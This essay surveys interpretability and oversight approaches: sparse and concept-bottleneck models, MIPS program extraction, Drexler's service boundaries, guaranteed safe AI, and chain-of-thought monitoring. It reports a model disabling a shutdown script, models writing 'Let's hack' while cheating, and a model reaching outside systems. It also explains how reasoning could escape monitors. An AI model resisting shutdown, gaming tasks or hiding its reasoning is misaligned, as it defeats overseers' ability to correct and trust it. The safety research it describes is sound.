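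One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with bridges that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a quotation with a single mark when it had opened with a double one. A similar experiment with the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

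They suggest doing this for narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception, as evidence for a safety case. But this is still post hoc interpretation, and the sparse model is a substitute that may not match the original.

### A language model with named concepts

Another way to make a network legible is to choose its concepts in advance. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each named concept on a list applies to the input, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. A model that identifies birds might first estimate whether the bird has red wings or a long beak. People can read the last step, which is often just a weighted sum.

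The list of concepts has to contain everything the task needs. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, models with a strict bottleneck often lose accuracy because they discard useful information that none of the concepts captures. This is a serious problem for language because nobody could list all the relevant concepts by hand.

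The company Guide Labs tried to solve this problem with automation and by letting some information bypass the list. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its model Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. Julius Adebayo, who had led the sanity checks on saliency maps, is one of its developers. The developers started with millions of documents, generated hundreds of millions of descriptive tags for them, and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A second model then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

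Steerling-8B has an ordinary transformer as its main body. Just before the output, the developers inserted a layer that represents each concept as a direction in the model's activity. The score of a possible next token is then a sum:

score = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of everything else

Suppose the word "offside" gets a score of 5, of which 3 comes from a football concept, 1 from a rules concept, and 1 from the unnamed part. If someone switches off the football concept at this layer, the score falls to exactly 2. This sum is the model's own calculation, unlike LIME's weighted sum. Users can also change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a concept, without further training.

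Only the addition is exact. A reader can see that the football concept contributed 3 to the sum, but not why the underlying transformer classified the text as being about football, or whether the label describes everything that activates the concept. Rudin's image networks had the same limitation. The sum also has an unlabeled remainder, which could include a dangerous tendency that nobody put on the list of concepts.

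Madsen and colleagues report that this design adds little overhead, and that the overhead does not grow as models get larger. The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The researchers also found that larger models relied more on the named concepts and separated them better from the unnamed part.

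The developer is making these claims about its own product, using its own measures of interpretability. An average within 10% could also hide larger losses on particular tasks. Still, the tradeoff is far smaller than for weight-sparse models, largely because the design leaves nearly all of the network as opaque as before.

### Turning networks into Python

If people want to read a network as a program, they could try to turn it into one. Olah had compared his work to recovering lost source code, and in 2024 a team at MIT automated this for very small networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a set of numbers, the hidden state, as their memory. Their method, MIPS, works like this:

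1. Train networks of different sizes on a task and keep the smallest that gets every test answer right.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that leaves its behaviour the same, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states and look for clusters or a regular grid. Label each cluster with bits, or each point on the grid with whole numbers.
4. Make a table of how the labels change with each new input, find the simplest formula that fits, and insert it into a Python program.

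For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. The clusters represent two bits, the digit the network writes and the digit it carries. In the resulting program, the two main rules are that the written digit is 1 if an odd number of the three incoming bits are 1, and the carry is 1 if at least two of them are. When the incoming carry is 0, the first rule is the same as the exactly-one rule.

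The program adds 3 (binary 011) and 1 (binary 001) from the right, as people do on paper:

| Step | Digits to add | Carried in | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The written digits, read from last to first, are 100, which is binary for 4. Nobody had shown the network this method, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder.

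Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to verify that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, not only those in the tests. They had to do part of this by hand. This is the kind of guarantee Fox hoped for, applied to an algorithm that a network learned in training. But the proof covers only the Python program, so anyone who wants the guarantee would have to run that program instead of the network.

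MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of the 62 tasks in the team's benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The team had dropped every task that its networks failed to learn perfectly, so the result measures how often MIPS could translate a network that already worked, not how often training followed by translation would succeed.

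MIPS failed for two main reasons. Sometimes noise in the hidden states caused a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fit. In other cases, such as when the network had to find the most common number in a list, it stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS could not describe because it looks for bits and whole numbers.

Even a correct program can be hard to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without its simplifying step produced a program with lines such as this:

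next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480

Without the simplifying step, the program returned 483 minus one of its variables. With it, MIPS produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are explicit Python, but only the second would help someone who did not already know the task.

The result also depends on how the clusters are labeled. There are 24 ways to assign two-bit labels to four clusters, and MIPS picks whichever gives the shortest program. This is sensible, but Méloux's many interpretations of one small network suggest that the shortest explanation may not be the only one that fits.

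Other researchers have since applied the idea to transformers. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses automatically written programs to explain attention. Goworek's team used language models to do the translation, but the models performed poorly on weights from ordinary training. A complete translation makes the whole algorithm legible, but so far this has been achieved only for networks so small that a programmer could usually have written the code directly.

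### Opaque services with visible boundaries

The engineer Eric Drexler did not think safety depended on legible networks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called it unwise to assume that future AI systems will be transparent throughout. He argued that people could still understand a large system well if they knew what each of its opaque parts was for and what passed between them.

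Much of the earlier worry was about a single AI that could improve itself and do everything. Drexler proposed that the same abilities could come from many separate services, such as translating, designing a part or checking a design. Some of these services would develop new services, so AI could improve AI without any one system rewriting itself. He thought this was safer and closer to how engineers already work, since they prefer to develop and test components separately.

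People could then control and monitor the system without reading any weights. They could limit the information a service receives, because it cannot pass on information it lacks, however it encodes its messages. For example, Drexler says nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that includes no language. People could also give a service access to an efficient outside tool during training. There would then be little pressure on it to develop the same ability internally, and people could see whenever it used the tool.

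Observers could also learn from which services a system requests, which Drexler calls a kind of "mind reading". A system that organises food production would normally request services for preparing and delivering food. A request for neurotoxin synthesis should raise an alarm, even if nobody understood how any of the services worked.

People would be able to see what job each part of the network was assigned and what the parts sent each other, but not how each part worked internally.

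Drexler's argument depends on each part having limited abilities. He expected, for example, that a vision system would be unable to prove theorems, because training penalises wasting resources on irrelevant skills. This is plausible for a narrow service, but many current products rely on one language model that can translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry. The most informative boundaries are therefore often inside an opaque network, where nobody can monitor them. For example, a request for advice on neurotoxins may stay within the model.

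Developers can still build boundaries around such a model, and they have good reason to. OpenAI tightened its network controls after a model reached outside systems, which suggests that making those boundaries hold takes continual work. Drexler warned that some combinations of harmless components could behave unexpectedly, and he did not claim that any particular set of controls would be enough. He also suggested training a network to detect what information another network's activity contains, but only where the other network is not trying to hide it.

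### Proving things about a system nobody can read

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set a much stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests and informal arguments cannot justify enough confidence in very capable AI, and that developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

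Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI can remain completely uninterpretable. For some tasks, people do not even need a proof about the AI, because they can check each output. In one example from the paper, a language model translates a program from C into Rust. A verifier then checks that the Rust program behaves the same as the original and lacks certain security flaws, regardless of how the model produced it.

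People also don't have to follow the proof themselves if they trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Writing proofs for software currently takes a lot of expert work, so Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems limited to mathematics and computer science will do most of this work.

Proving that MYCIN never recommends tetracycline when the recorded age is under 8 doesn't require a world model, because the claim is only about the program's inputs and outputs. But the restriction is meant to protect children's teeth, and whether it does depends on facts outside the program.

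Suppose the specification is that no more than one young patient in 10,000 receives a drug that stains teeth. The world model includes a list of these drugs and the rate at which staff enter the wrong age, which is up to one patient in 1,000. The verifier would therefore not certify a program that relies on a single entry. If two people enter the age independently and the program stops when they disagree, both entries will be wrong for at most one patient in a million, and the program can pass.

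This proof covers typing errors, which the simpler one did not. But it assumes that the two people make mistakes independently, that one patient in 1,000 is a correct limit, and that the list of drugs is complete.

Dalrymple and colleagues, then, mostly want people to understand the assumptions. The specification and, ideally, the world model are legible, so outsiders can inspect them and argue about them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank several ways of producing a world model by how much safety each would offer. A trained simulator that nobody can read comes near the bottom, and models that experts have fully audited rank considerably higher. A black-box world model would move the opacity to another part of the system without reducing it.

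Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough, especially because it includes people.

Their first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose there is a proof that the system stays safe for n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The probability that the system is safe in the real world is then at least

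(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% over 1,000 steps, but only about 37% over 10,000. The guarantee becomes weaker as the model becomes less reliable, as it should. But it depends on knowing ε, which is hard to estimate because it includes the chance of errors that nobody has thought of. An estimate that is too low would make the guarantee look stronger than it is.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could only carry out a complicated plan to take over if it could predict the world well, so if dangerous AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is a good answer to the claim that no such model could exist. However, an AI might make its predictions using weights that nobody can read, while the proposal works best with a model that people can audit. They concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy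 or interpretability.

They suggest avoiding this choice by having the world model allow a wide range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe whatever people do within that range. A wider range makes a mistaken assumption less likely but the proof harder. For example, if a delivery robot had to be safe however recklessly pedestrians behaved, the only way to guarantee safety might be to keep it in the depot.

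The last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone who tests a self-driving car for a million miles also assumes, for example, that other drivers will not become more aggressive once they are used to it. This seems right and is probably the best argument for the proposal. It shows that proofs are not alone in depending on assumptions that may be wrong, though it does not make the world model any more accurate.

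Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that monitors whether the assumptions in its world model still hold and, if they seem about to fail, switches to a simpler backup system with a more modest guarantee. This limits the damage from a wrong assumption if the car can detect the problem in time and a safe fallback exists. A car can often slow down and stop, but an equivalent fallback is harder to identify for an AI that gives medical or political advice.

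The guaranteed safe AI proposal looks most useful for narrow tasks, such as translating code or preventing a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens. It is much further from guaranteeing the safety of a general assistant, because nobody knows how to specify "harmful advice" precisely or model all its consequences. The approach could show why a system will solve its problem even if nobody understands the network, but stating the problem exactly is still as hard as it was for Soares and Fallenstein in 2014.

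### Reasoning in plain language

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text makes part of a model's work readable, although nobody designed the network itself to be legible. Google DeepMind read Gemini's chain of thought and found out why the model had disabled a shutdown script.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the chance to read a model's chain of thought a unique opportunity for AI safety. The paper has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They propose that developers use automated monitors, usually other language models, to read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. When a model cheats on a task, its chain of thought often states this explicitly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

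The chain of thought is more informative than a model's ordinary report on its own work, because the model also uses it as memory. Inside a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but not back down. It can return to the lower layers only through the text, when the model writes a token and then reads it from the first layer.

In a model with 100 layers, a calculation that never passes through written text can go through at most about 100 layers in a row. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, each depending on the one before, the chain can be up to 100,000 layers long. So if a task is hard enough, the model has to put some of its reasoning into the text.

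People may still be unable to understand the text, since a model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learn to write from enormous amounts of human language. On easier tasks, a model could keep its thoughts out of the text, but it often writes them down anyway, which lets a monitor catch some misbehaviour.

The steps in the text are legible, but what the network does between one token and the next is not. Even on a hard task, the harmful part of the reasoning might be short enough for the network to do without writing it out. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

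They call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how companies happen to train models now, and they describe four ways it could disappear.

Enough reinforcement learning might weaken the habits that language models learn from human text, including reasoning in readable English. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't require readable reasoning, and earlier experiments found that models can drift away from it.

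Developers could also make the chain of thought less accurate by training it directly. If they reward reasoning that is shorter or sounds more polite, the model might write what earns the reward instead of what it is using to reach its answer. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to training against a detector of bad thoughts. To avoid this problem, developers have to leave some unpleasant reasoning uncorrected so that they can keep seeing it.

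Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may teach the model to make its reasoning look good too. Repeatedly using a monitor to fix flaws in training may also select for models whose flaws the monitor misses, just as repeated audits can.

Finally, companies could change the architecture. Researchers have built models that reason by passing lists of numbers back to themselves, without turning them into words. A model could do long chains of reasoning this way, which would remove the main reason to expect its reasoning to be readable. It might also be more capable, so competition could push companies to adopt this design.

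Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well people can monitor each new model and publish the results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to begin. A language model rates the chain of thought for legibility and for coverage, which is roughly how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models.

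Korbak and colleagues suggest that when monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. But they think a small loss of monitorability could be worth accepting if training the model's reasoning directly might make the model much safer. The developer would then need another way to check that the model had become safer, since its written reasoning would be weaker evidence than before.
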